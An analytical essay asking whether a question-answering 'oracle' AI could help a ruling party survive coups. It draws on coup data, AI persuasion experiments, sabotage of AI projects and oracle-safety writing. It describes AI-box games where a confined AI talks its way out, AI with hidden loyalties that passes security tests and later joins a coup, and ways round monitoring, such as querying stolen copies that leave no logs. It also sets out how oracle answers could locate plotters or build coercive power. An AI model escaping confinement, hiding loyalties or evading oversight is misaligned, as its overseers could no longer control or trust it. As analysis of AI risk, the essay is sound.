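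Success rates have a similar bias, because plotters who expect to fail usually don't try, so we mostly observe attempts that somebody thought would work. Zhu argues that if plotters would gain about as much from success as they would lose from failure, they should act only when their chance of success is above one half, and notes that the actual success rate is 49.9%. That rate is weak support for the argument, because if plotters judged their chances correctly and followed this rule, the average attempt should succeed clearly more than half the time. Either they are too optimistic, or many would act on worse odds. Zhu also tested whether the hidden factors that lead to attempts also make them succeed. The estimated correlation was high, at 0.71, but so uncertain that it could easily have arisen by chance.

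Coup attempts against democracies typically target very unpopular leaders, according to a Good Authority article on the failed 2016 coup in Turkey, which called Erdoğan an exception. In Thailand, protesters had openly asked for the 2014 coup. If this pattern holds, the average success rate of coups comes mostly from attempts against leaders whom few people would defend, and a party with real popular support should be more likely to survive one. But popular support is not reliable protection, since the armies in Algeria and Myanmar intervened precisely because the winners were popular enough to govern without them.

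The coup data also leave out many defeats, which biases them in the other direction. Parliament voted Khan out of office, and the courts jailed him. González never became the sitting executive, so nobody could unseat him. Yoon was already the executive when he sent in the troops. None of these events fits Powell and Thyne's definition, and neither would a foreign blockade. The data therefore cover only the coup, one of the three plans that the advised party's rivals are considering. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026), in *Coup leaders*, find that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020 and civilians led only a few, so a defeated politician usually has to find an officer willing to lead the coup. Bermeo's list also omits Algeria in 1992, presumably because a country that has never completed a free election does not yet count as a democracy. The list can therefore miss cases where an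 army stops a country's first transfer of power.

Some winners were not attacked because they had made concessions beforehand, and these cases are the hardest to identify. In June 1989 Poland's Solidarity movement, which began as a trade union, won 99 of the 100 seats in the Senate and every seat it could contest in the lower house. The Communists still commanded the army and police, and Soviet troops were stationed in the country. Solidarity had agreed in advance that the Communists and their allies would keep 65% of the lower house. After the election, some of its members helped elect General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who had imposed martial law in 1981, as president by a single vote. Solidarity then led the government but left the defence and interior ministries to Communist generals. By the end of 1990 its leader, Lech Wałęsa, was president. Moscow's decision not to intervene mattered at least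 as much as these concessions, and there is no way to test how much difference the concessions made.

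## Could superhuman advice hold a position that rivals attack by force?

Some of the winners who fell, such as Gregory VII and Savonarola, made mistakes that better advice might have prevented. The advised party has an oracle to warn it against such mistakes, so it should have a better chance of keeping its position than they did. How much better depends on what advice can still do once soldiers start to move. Suppose the party asks the oracle only how to persuade people, what others will do next and how to coordinate its own side, never how to get soldiers or weapons.

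### What the party needs under attack

A coup can be over in a day, while a blockade or a campaign to reverse a coup takes months. Either way, the party needs roughly five things, and advice can supply only part of each.

| Need | When it matters | What advice could add | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Days or weeks before | Signs of a plot in transfers, cancelled leave or fuel orders | Legal grounds to arrest anyone |
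| Loyal commanders | First hours | Whom to call first, and what would reassure him | A leader who is still free, and a working telephone |
| A public that turns out | First night, then for months | Where to gather, and which strikes would hurt most | People willing to risk being shot |
| Foreign support | Days to months | What each government would want in return | Ships, aircraft and money |
| Divided attackers | Throughout | Which plotters distrust each other | Someone who can reach them with an offer |

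These needs depend on each other. Foreign troops helped Benin's president, who was still free, but not Niger's, whose own guards had seized him. Three hours' warning could help the party more than better speeches afterwards, because a leader who is still free can ask in person for everything else it needs.

Even an excellent forecaster would have trouble with plots, however, because so few officers take part in them. Suppose that 5 of an army's 1,000 officers are plotting, and that the oracle spots 90% of plotters and wrongly suspects only 2% of the others. On average it names 4.5 plotters and about 20 innocent officers, so the share of its suspects who are guilty is

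4.5 / (4.5 + 19.9) ≈ 18%.

If the party dismissed them all, some twenty loyal officers would have a grievance, and their friends would wonder who was next. Milder steps, such as moving a suspect's unit away from the capital for a season, would do less harm.

Used carefully, such warnings could still keep the party in office much longer. If better warning cut the yearly risk of a successful attack from 2% to 1%, the party's chance of lasting fifty years would rise from about 36% to about 61%. Cutting the risk to 0.2% would raise that chance to about 90%. These figures assume that the oracle works every year and that plotters don't learn to hide from it.

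### How well AI persuades

The party also has to persuade commanders, crowds and foreign governments, and researchers have tested AI much more thoroughly as a persuader than as a detector of plots. Two large studies appeared in Nature and Science in 2025. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), conversations with chatbots before the 2024 American election moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland the next year, they moved opposition supporters by up to ten points. About one in ten respondents in those two countries changed their answer about how they would vote, compared with about one in 25 in the United States.

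David Rand, a senior author of the papers, cautioned that such answers are not actual votes. Participants in the Nature study also knew an AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025), the publisher's news site, said it was unclear whether the effects would appear in real campaigns. After a month, about half of the effect remained in Britain and a third in the United States.

In the larger of the two studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), nearly 77,000 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 models, according to Vargiu and Nai's summary in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). Each tenfold increase in a model's computing power made it about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. At that rate, a gain of ten points would take more than a million times as much computing power, though developers can also train a model specifically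 to persuade.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment with 5,267 people on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. People who talked to a chatbot were persuaded no more than those who watched a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds.

None of this tested AI against the best human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

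The human persuaders were skilled and had strong reasons to do well. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, helped choose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and half of them had held at least 10,000 such conversations. The tournament winners were the top tenth or so of more than 1,100 people who had competed at the same task.

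| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group the human came from. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

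The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. After a typical gap of ten months, the AI's effect on the policy questions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared for both. One conversation can still have a small effect most of a year later, but a party that depended on such conversations would have to keep having them.

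### From a survey to a barracks

No participant in these experiments was a soldier under orders or faced a threat. Participants lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and the largest sum at stake in the donation experiment was £1. An officer deciding whether to join a coup risks prison, and he would learn nothing about what his colleagues will do from a private conversation that raises his opinion of the government by 13 points.

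Changing people's opinions also doesn't always change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults and found sizable effects on actions such as signing a real petition with one's name and email address. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that conversations packed with information, which work best for changing opinions, were less effective at getting people to act. Signing a petition is also a much milder act than standing in front of a tank.

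The reason for the AI's lead matters especially for an oracle. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to the debaters' speed and length, it had no lead over the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching. The limited AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Persuasion rose with the number of claims, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

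Forty-three debaters practised for eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. They became only one point more persuasive, which may have been chance.

This is a problem for a party whose members deliver the oracle's advice themselves. A minister who telephones a colonel speaks at human speed, and he may persuade the colonel no better than a well-prepared debater would. The party could avoid this problem by letting the public question the oracle directly, since the oracle would still only be answering questions, even with millions of citizens using it. The coaching also took place before the conversations, so the results do not show how a minister would do if the oracle suggested each sentence as he spoke.

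Reaching people would also be difficult. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm sent over 3 million text messages during the 2026 American midterm campaign, which led to about 35,000 conversations with voters, or roughly 1.2%. At that rate, the party would have to send 60 million messages to talk to 700,000 people, or 3.5% of a country of 20 million, and those people might still not come out to protest. People would answer more readily during a coup than during a congressional race, but the plotters might have shut down the network by then.

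The experiments do fit a coup in one respect. The party needs people to hold firm for only a night or a week, so an effect that fades within months could be enough if it came at the right moment. The AI would have to reach officers just before or during the attack, when plotters have the most reason to keep them off their phones.

### Does better planning run into limits?

Besides persuading people, the oracle could plan, and a party that saw further ahead than everyone else might never face a coup. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman give reasons to doubt this in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). They expected AI to surpass people at engineering, hacking and much of science, but not to have a large advantage in long-term strategy.

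Barak and Edelman's central claim is that better information processing brings diminishing returns as plans reach further into the future. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a rule of thumb for tomorrow's weather, but for a day several months away it does little better than the seasonal average. They think companies and countries also become unpredictable beyond some point, however clever the forecaster, because the many people in them react to each other.

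They supported this with test scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, members of parliament about 0.7 and mayors about 0.6. They argued that if this kind of ability were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

That is weak evidence about the advised party. Parties also choose candidates for their loyalty, ambition and connections, and no Swedish conscript was as far above the rest as a superhuman system might be. The scores suggest that high ability isn't what gets people into leading positions, but they don't measure how much it would help someone who already holds one.

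Barak and Edelman also compared two ways for a company to use AI. An AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains its suggestion in terms people can check, such as selling at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive pursues a strategy that it may be unable to explain briefly, much as a chess program may give up its queen for reasons that depend on millions of possible continuations. The company gains only if it follows the whole strategy on trust. They found it plausible that advisers would be useful for high-level strategy, but saw little or no evidence for the benefits of an AI chief executive.

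At first, the oracle would only advise the party. If it recommended postponing a vote because three members were about to rebel, the party's leaders could check. But some advice for preventing a coup might be harder to check, like the chess program's sacrifice. Suppose the oracle told the party to dismiss a popular general now because he would join an alliance against the party in four years. Nobody could confirm this, and dismissing him might itself create the alliance. As the party followed more of this advice blindly, the oracle would take over more of the governing.

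Barak and Edelman expected AI's advantage to be greatest in short-range planning and to shrink over longer periods. A coup lasts hours or days and depends on a few dozen people, so it falls within the short range. Preventing one through appointments and trustworthy promises takes years. The oracle's advice might therefore be best during a coup, when the party can do least with it.

A reader commenting on their essay objected that an AI needs to find only one strategy that people can't match, while their argument has to rule out every such strategy. This is a fair point about an attacker, but the advised party is defending a position, so one brilliant plan would not be enough if its rivals could find an attack it did not cover.

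In 2022, Barak and Edelman doubted that AI could become exceptionally good at social manipulation, and compared the task to talking a dog out of its bone. The 2026 experiments count against this, because no debater or canvasser did better than the AI. But when the AI had to write at human speed, it was no better than the coached debaters, and persuasiveness rose only slowly with model size. The evidence so far suggests that AI is a tireless and very well-informed persuader, with no sign that it can make arguments people find impossible to resist.

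They also wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for success, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since used it to train general-purpose models in mathematics and programming, so that remark is out of date. Their explanation of why long plans are hard to learn has held up better. If each step of a plan has a probability d of leading to a dead end, the share of attempts that get through H steps is

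(1 − d)ᴴ.

With d at 10% and 50 steps, about one attempt in 200 reaches the end and gives the system any information about success. A programming model can make thousands of attempts and run a test on each, but nobody can replay a coup thousands of times, and the few hundred on record happened in very different countries.

### Would slightly better persuasion be enough?

A more recent post on the forum LessWrong, *slightly super persuasion will do*, argues that an AI would not need extraordinary foresight to take power. The AI could choose ambitious people, help them rise, drop those who failed and put more effort into those who made progress. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon used human abilities to take over states, so the post concludes that a more capable system could do the same through human proxies. Lenin failed for years before war gave him an opportunity, and an AI could wait too.

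A little arithmetic shows why numbers help. If each proxy has an independent chance r of taking power, the chance that at least one of k proxies succeeds is

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

With r at 1% and 100 proxies, this is about 63%. The post also cites people who have damaged their own lives under the influence of chatbots as evidence that an AI could find willing helpers. It suggests the heads of AI companies as the first targets, since their systems reach almost a billion people and write code that runs nearly everywhere.

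The calculation works better for winning power somewhere than for keeping a particular office. If the advised party loses its own country, it cannot make up for that with a success elsewhere. It could still use the idea on a smaller scale, by preparing several possible successors and building ties with many commanders so that no single arrest would end its rule.

The historical examples also involve force. Napoleon's soldiers drove the deputies out of their chamber in 1799, and Lenin's followers had armed Red Guards. Hitler had a private army of storm troopers, and his first attempt at power failed in 1923 when the Munich police opened fire. These men used persuasion to gather armed followers, so the examples support the post's claim that persuasion can lead to power. They don't show that anyone can keep power by persuasion after armed opponents appear.

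*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a similar scenario, in which an AI persuades a dictator to serve its goals by offering technological or political advantages. Since the dictator commands soldiers, the AI would rely on his coercive backing. The scenario is a warning about what could happen, and nobody has tested it.

The post answers an objection from its writer's friend, who thought there was "mostly an efficient market for power". In an efficient financial market, nobody can keep making easy profits, because other traders notice the opportunity and use it up. The friend thought societies react similarly to anyone who finds a new way to gain power. Unlike software, which may stay vulnerable until someone repairs it, people notice strange events and push back.

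There is some evidence on each side. After coaching, the debaters made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, so they did copy the AI, but copying it didn't make them much more persuasive. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so people may be slow to develop resistance.

The comparison with markets is also loose. A trader who sees an underpriced share can buy it at once, while the opponents of a rising leader have to find each other and agree to act. Ambitious people can therefore gain great power in a crisis before anyone stops them. A party that has won three elections in a row no longer has this advantage, because its rivals have had years to organize. They can also abandon the kind of contest they keep losing.

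One commenter on the post suggested that the AI could instead serve as an intermediary between people who would not otherwise work together. Five people with different skills who all trust the same intermediary could achieve a good deal, even if the AI were not especially clever. The advised party's supporters might use the oracle this way during a coup. If everyone knew that everyone else was asking it where to gather, each could infer from its answer where the others were likely to go. This could help the crowd more than eloquence would, but only while the oracle was running and people believed its answers were genuine.

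### Rivals with good advisers

The party's rivals could have an oracle too. CBS News reports that a growing number of American campaigns use AI to text voters, including the campaign of a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI". If politicians who dislike the technology adopt it for fear of falling behind, no party is likely to remain its only user for long.

Plotters could ask an oracle which officers to approach, which to avoid and what to broadcast on the first morning of a coup. Even if both sides had equally good advice, the party would be less safe than before, because the plotters choose when to strike. The party would also lose the advantage that made it dominant. Its rivals might then win some elections, however, and have less reason to plot.

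Good advice on both sides might prevent some fights, because two oracles that gave the same honest forecast would remove much of the uncertainty that keeps the two sides from settling in Fearon's bargaining model. But the terms of the settlement would then reflect each side's forecast chance of winning a fight. If both sides knew that the rivals had a 40% chance, as in the worked example, the rivals could insist on 1.5 of the 5 that office was worth. The outcome would depend less on the party's skill at bluffing and bargaining and more on the army's loyalty.

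An advantage based on superhuman advice also depends on who supplies the oracle. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if everyone has equal access to persuasive AI, influence could pass to the companies that build it, since they can decide which positions their models argue for. A party that rents its oracle could lose it if the company changed its policy or a government pressured the company.

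### Attacks on the oracle

Rivals who fear the party's advice can seize the computers that run the oracle instead of attacking the party, much as Philomelus seized the sanctuary at Delphi. This may be easier than a coup. The rivals would not have to shoot at a crowd or arrest a president, a judge might approve the seizure as part of an investigation into campaign law, and fewer people would risk their lives for computers than for a leader they had elected.

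Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe how states might do this to each other. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that any major state would sabotage a rival's project before letting it build an AI that promised it total dominance. Because every state can expect this, none can safely make the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also describe a series of increasingly serious actions, most of which have a domestic equivalent.

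| Step | Against a rival state's AI project | Against the party's oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spy on developers' messages, devices and buildings | Read the questions that the party asks |
| Covert sabotage | Steal the model or quietly spoil its training | Copy the model, or alter it so that its advice gets slightly worse |
| Open cyberattack | Disable cooling or power | Cut off the network |
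| Physical attack | Bomb the datacentre | Send police or soldiers into the building |
| Wider hostilities | Threaten targets unrelated to AI | Arrest the people who use the oracle |

The quieter steps could hurt the party most. The party's questions to the oracle would reveal which officers it distrusted and what it would concede in a negotiation. If someone altered the oracle to give wrong answers only about one general, the party might not find out until he moved his troops. Asking for reasons and checking them would give leaders some protection, but they would have none if they had become used to following unexplained advice.

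The physical steps are hard to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a datacentre above ground has no defence against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building one above ground, and would cost several hundred billion dollars in total. A party without its own soldiers could not keep out even a police unit.

But that argument is mainly about projects that are still training a powerful system, which takes enormous numbers of chips. Answering one party's questions with a finished model would take far fewer, so the party could keep spare copies in several countries. Each copy would make the model harder to destroy but easier to steal, and a rival who stole one would have an equally good adviser. Copies abroad would also depend on foreign governments for protection.

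The party could prepare for losing its oracle by asking it for plans in advance. Printed instructions for the first day of a coup, with a list of people to call and places to meet, would still be usable in a power cut. They would be less useful if the plotters did something unexpected or arrested an official who was carrying the list.

Threats of sabotage may also not restrain anyone for long. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that such deterrence is stable only if states can see each other's projects clearly and sabotage them. Both conditions probably hold while training leading systems takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they may not hold later. To sabotage the oracle, the party's rivals would have to know that it existed and where it ran, though three easy victories in a row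 would at least make them look for an explanation.

No state is yet known to have used open sabotage to stop another's bid for AI dominance, so this account is a forecast. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, is a partial precedent. Iran continued to enrich uranium afterwards, which suggests that sabotage can delay a determined government without stopping it.

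### What nobody has tested

Good experimental evidence shows that AI can change opinions in short written conversations, and that it does so better than skilled people writing at their own speed. The evidence that it can make people act is more limited and concerns actions that demand little of them. Only arguments and analogies address the questions that matter most in an attack by force, such as whether an AI could keep a frightened officer in his barracks or detect a plot without accusing many innocent people.

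Experiments could get somewhat closer. Researchers could pay groups of volunteers to play a game like the two colonels', in which anyone who resists alone loses real money, and let an AI talk to some of them before they choose. They could see whether the AI changed what people expected of each other or only how much they liked one side. Retired officers could play a simulated coup with AI advisers on one side, both or neither. Neither experiment would reproduce the fear of being jailed or shot.

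Barnett and Scher list as an open question whether a national AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage through propaganda, manipulation and persuasion instead of physical attacks, cyberattacks or economic strength. Their question is about a project run by the United States, which already has an army, nuclear weapons and allies to protect its computers. Even if persuasion were enough for that project, we would still not know whether it could protect a party without these defenses.

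## Does limiting an AI to answers limit the power of its user?

The advised party has so far asked its oracle how to persuade people, what they will do next and how to coordinate its supporters. It could also ask how to get soldiers. If the answers were good enough, the party could acquire coercive backing and would no longer have to survive without it. The safety of an answers-only AI therefore depends partly on what its users can do with the answers.

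### An AI that acts by itself

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried that a superintelligent AI might have flawed goals and the power to pursue them. Solving that problem in general had proved harder than expected, so they studied a narrower approach, an "oracle" AI that only answers questions. Someone can then examine each answer before acting on it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

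In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared oracles with "genies", which carry out one command and then wait for the next, and "sovereigns", which pursue broad aims without waiting for commands. Oracles are the easiest to confine because they need little contact with the outside world beyond questions and answers. Their builders can also restrict the answers, for example to yes or no, which leaves the AI little room for manipulative arguments.

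Most of the remaining dangers these writers discuss come from the AI itself. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the 2012 paper, describes games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, played a confined AI and tried to talk another person into letting him out. He succeeded in three games out of five, though his opponents stood to get $10 if they refused. Five games with such small stakes are weak evidence of how well trained staff would guard a real system, but a real AI might also be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

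Yudkowsky doubted that an oracle could be just a tool. According to LessWrong's wiki, he argued informally that any system that finds correct beliefs among many wrong ones is already pursuing a goal, and could pursue it better with more computers. In the extreme case, it might turn everything around it into computing hardware to answer one question more accurately. This worry applies only to a system that makes plans to become more accurate, and a calculator finds the right answer among many wrong ones without making any.

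To address these worries, operators could reset the oracle after each question so that it cannot build up long-term plans. Another proposed remedy is to put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate, so that a lie works only if they all happen to tell the same one. Neither remedy restrains a user with bad intentions. If three oracles independently gave him the same correct advice on how to sideline a court, comparing their answers would reveal no problem.

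These writers also saw users as a danger. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* mentions that owners could use an oracle selfishly or destructively. Bostrom warned that an oracle might give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. An online explainer, *Why can't we just build an "oracle AI" whose only goal is to answer questions?*, calls misuse perhaps the most obvious problem.

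The two dangers can also make each other worse. People may come to depend so heavily on an oracle that nobody dares to turn it off. A party that owed its office to an oracle would be especially reluctant to, even if it noticed that the answers had started to favour somebody else.

### Answers for anyone who asks

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that a safe oracle is much easier to build than a safe autonomous AI. Communists, libertarians, nationalists and religious groups would each want to give an autonomous AI their own values, but they would all agree that a safe oracle is an AI that stays in its box and answers accurately. For this purpose, the paper adds, the difference between Hitler and Gandhi doesn't matter. That may be right about the engineering, but it is also a good reason to worry about who uses oracles, because a safe one would answer Hitler as accurately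 as Gandhi.

Restricting an AI to answers limits what it does, but not what people ask about or what they do with the reply. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors describe a system's agency as depending on its intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and its "affordances", meaning the range of things it can do. Their example of someone with no affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed.

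Yet the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby, who had the syndrome and could control little more than one eyelid, wrote a memoir by blinking to select letters while an assistant wrote them down. He could act through somebody willing to turn his blinks into a book. The user of an oracle can likewise turn its answers into action but, unlike Bauby's assistant, also chooses the goal.

Limiting the oracle to yes-or-no answers protects the party from the AI's eloquence, but it hardly reduces the party's power over its officers. Suppose again that 5 officers out of 1,000 are plotting, but that the oracle now knows exactly who they are. The party can ask whether there is a plotter among the first 500 names on a list, then among the first 250 or 750, and so on. Each question halves the range, so ten questions are enough to find the first plotter, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The party can then repeat the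 search on the names after his. It will have all five after about fifty questions, and the answers take up about as much computer memory as a six-letter word.

Limiting the oracle to predictions leaves a similar gap. An oracle that makes no recommendations could still forecast the results of dismissing a general and of promoting him. The party would get its advice anyway by asking about twenty options and choosing the one with the best forecast.

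### From advice to soldiers

An elected government has legal command of the army, so winning office is the most direct route from advice to force. Once in office, the government could use an oracle to help it choose commanders who will obey its orders. If a tenth of the senior posts fall vacant each year, choosing half of the commanders by filling vacancies would take at least five years. Dismissing commanders would be faster, but rivals who saw their support in the army shrinking would then have a reason to attack at once.

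A party could also recruit armed followers of its own. The Nazi storm troopers grew from a small group in 1921 to roughly 400,000 men in 1932. They marched in uniform, so others could see them and had a chance to stop them. The German government banned them in April 1932, but its successor lifted the ban two months later in return for Hitler's promise to tolerate the new cabinet.

Good forecasts can earn money, and money can buy guards and weapons. An investor who doubled a million dollars every year would have about a billion after ten years, although large trades move prices and other investors would copy someone who was never wrong. Wealth offers little protection against a government. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was Russia's richest man and was giving money to opposition parties when armed officers arrested him on his private plane in October 2003. He spent ten years in prison, and the state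 took over most of his oil company.

An oracle could also supply designs for new technology, which people would then have to build. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to eventually do most of the work of improving AI, so that even a small lead would keep growing. The leading country could then develop new weapons, missile defences, cyberattacks and much faster factories, and could disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. The paper adds that it is unclear whether the winning country would stay stable internally.

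Much of the predicted power, including drone swarms and automated industries, depends on machines that act. If the AI could only answer questions, somebody would still have to raise the money, build the factories, hire the engineers and test the results.

### People who can refuse

All four routes need many people who can refuse, and all four take time and leave visible signs. This is the strongest reason to think that an answers-only AI limits its user's power. How much protection this gives depends on how often people refuse and what happens when they do.

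In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. The refusals did not stop Nixon, but they showed the public that something was wrong, and within two weeks he had to accept a new prosecutor. An AI that only answers questions could have drafted the order and might have predicted the reaction, but it could not have carried out the dismissal.

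The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a less encouraging case. It employed around 130,000 people at its peak in 1944, and most of them did not know what they were making. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who did know, left late that year after learning that Germany had given up its own bomb programme. He is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience, and the work continued.

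People can refuse to work toward a project's purpose only if they understand it, and many of the scientists who understood the Manhattan Project thought it was right. The government also had wartime secrecy and about $2 billion to spend, which no opposition party could match. A party in office might come closer, and an AI that only answers questions could even advise it on how to divide up a project so that few of the people involved knew its purpose.

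### Machines in place of people

Agents and automated weapons could remove this check, because a ruler who has them needs fewer people. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, made this point to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025. Launching a coup, running Amazon or invading a country currently requires many people to cooperate, which limits how extreme the project can be. She expects this limit to disappear once a small group can do the same work with AI systems that follow its instructions.

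Hadshar had made this argument at greater length with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Political or military leaders might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The people who build AI might give it a hidden loyalty, so that military robots would pass every security test, be deployed by an army, and then join a coup. Senior people in a company or government might also keep exclusive access to an AI with superhuman skill in strategy, weapons design, persuasion or hacking.

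An oracle could create the danger of exclusive access, because its answers can include strategy and weapons designs. It might also have a hidden loyalty and, for example, give worse advice whenever good advice would hurt its builder. But it could not replace soldiers. The table below compares who would do the work of keeping a ruler in power.

| Work | With an oracle | With agents | With agents and automated weapons |
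|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts, plans and drafts | AI | AI | AI |
| Payments, messages and records | Officials | Mostly AI | Mostly AI |
| Watching opponents | Police, with AI analysis | Mostly AI | Mostly AI |
| Arrests and guarding buildings | Soldiers and police | Soldiers and police | Mostly machines |

Even an oracle can take over some work that people might refuse to do. A government lawyer's refusal to draft an unlawful decree matters less if an AI can draft it. But someone still has to sign the decree, and others have to enforce it. As long as the enforcers are human, Hume's point that a ruler must lead his guards by their opinion applies to the oracle's user too.

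Today's unmanned weapons also need people. In 2011 the American air force said it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. Mechanics and fuel suppliers can refuse to work, and programmers can alter the software. Better automation would reduce the number of people whose loyalty a ruler needs.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers set and enforce rules against using AI to seize power. An AI that followed such rules would refuse unlawful orders, as a good soldier would. But one soldier can refuse before the others do, while thousands of copies of the same system would probably all refuse or all obey. Anyone who could retrain the system could change every copy at once. These are good reasons for governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend.

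Hadshar, however, told Qureshi that she was mostly imagining organisations with huge AI workforces rather than robot armies. These organisations would turn public opinion against their opponents and make deals with other powerful groups. Elections might continue while a few people decided foreign policy and investment. Much of this can be done with words, so an oracle could help. But her scenario also depends on AI doing most paid work, which would leave ordinary people with no labour to withhold. An AI limited to answers would replace far fewer workers, and the rest could still strike against whoever had seized power.

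### From oracle to agent

Bengio and his co-authors propose a newer version of the oracle called "Scientist AI". One part would form theories to explain the data it receives, and another would use those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. Developers would train the system to explain the world rather than to achieve goals in it.

They also considered how forecasts can affect events. An AI's announcement that a candidate will win may help him win. The Scientist AI could avoid this by making predictions about an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence. Its developers could also add a second copy as a guardrail, which would withhold an answer if publishing it would influence the world unethically. The paper's example of such influence is an election, so a party that asked this system how to win its next campaign might get no answer.

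The Scientist AI design is meant to prevent accidental loss of control, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that preventing misuse needs further measures. A user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by asking how to reach a goal, following the advice, reporting what happened and asking again. A person who carries out each step works at human speed and can stop, but a short program could repeat the cycle thousands of times with nobody to object. So whether an AI "only answers questions" depends on what its users connect it to as well as how it works internally.

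Bengio and his co-authors suggest guarding against misuse with technical guardrails, security around the system, and laws. The guardrail would estimate the probability of harm and block anything above an acceptable level of risk. But people would have to choose that level, and they might raise it when it got in their way. Someone who controlled the computers could also leave the guardrail out. The guardrail would therefore protect the public from a user only while somebody else could control that user.

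The industry has mostly gone in the other direction. Bengio and his co-authors wrote in early 2025 that the leading companies were increasingly trying to build agents that could plan and act in almost any kind of work. The leading systems of late 2026 can write and run programs, operate other software and work on one task for hours. They typically use the cycle that Bengio and his co-authors warned about, in which a model writes an instruction, a program carries it out, and the result goes into the next question to the model. People can still just ask these systems questions, but a rule limiting them to answers would remove much of what customers pay for.

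### Rules about who may ask, and what

If one person can put any question to an oracle, he can act on the answer before anybody else knows about it. Shared control addresses this weakness. For example, the oracle might run only when four of five keyholders agree, with the government choosing three, the courts one and the opposition one. The government would need the consent of at least one outsider. Few parties would want to discuss their campaign plans with a keyholder from the other side, so the rule suits public business, such as planning for an epidemic, better than party advice. Keyholders have no force of their own to keep out a minister who controls the police, so the rule also needs officers who will enforce it against him.

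Keeping records of the questions users ask an AI can make it harder for them to plot in secret. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests testing an oracle's honesty by selecting a random sample of its answers after it has given them and checking each one thoroughly. Inspectors could check users' questions the same way. If they read a random 5% of all questions, and a plan to take control of the army requires 50 revealing ones, their chance of missing all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

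This works only if the inspectors can recognise a revealing question, and questions put to a stolen copy of the oracle would leave no record. The records would also be worth stealing, so the inspectors would have to keep them secret for some time, and both sides would have to trust the inspectors.

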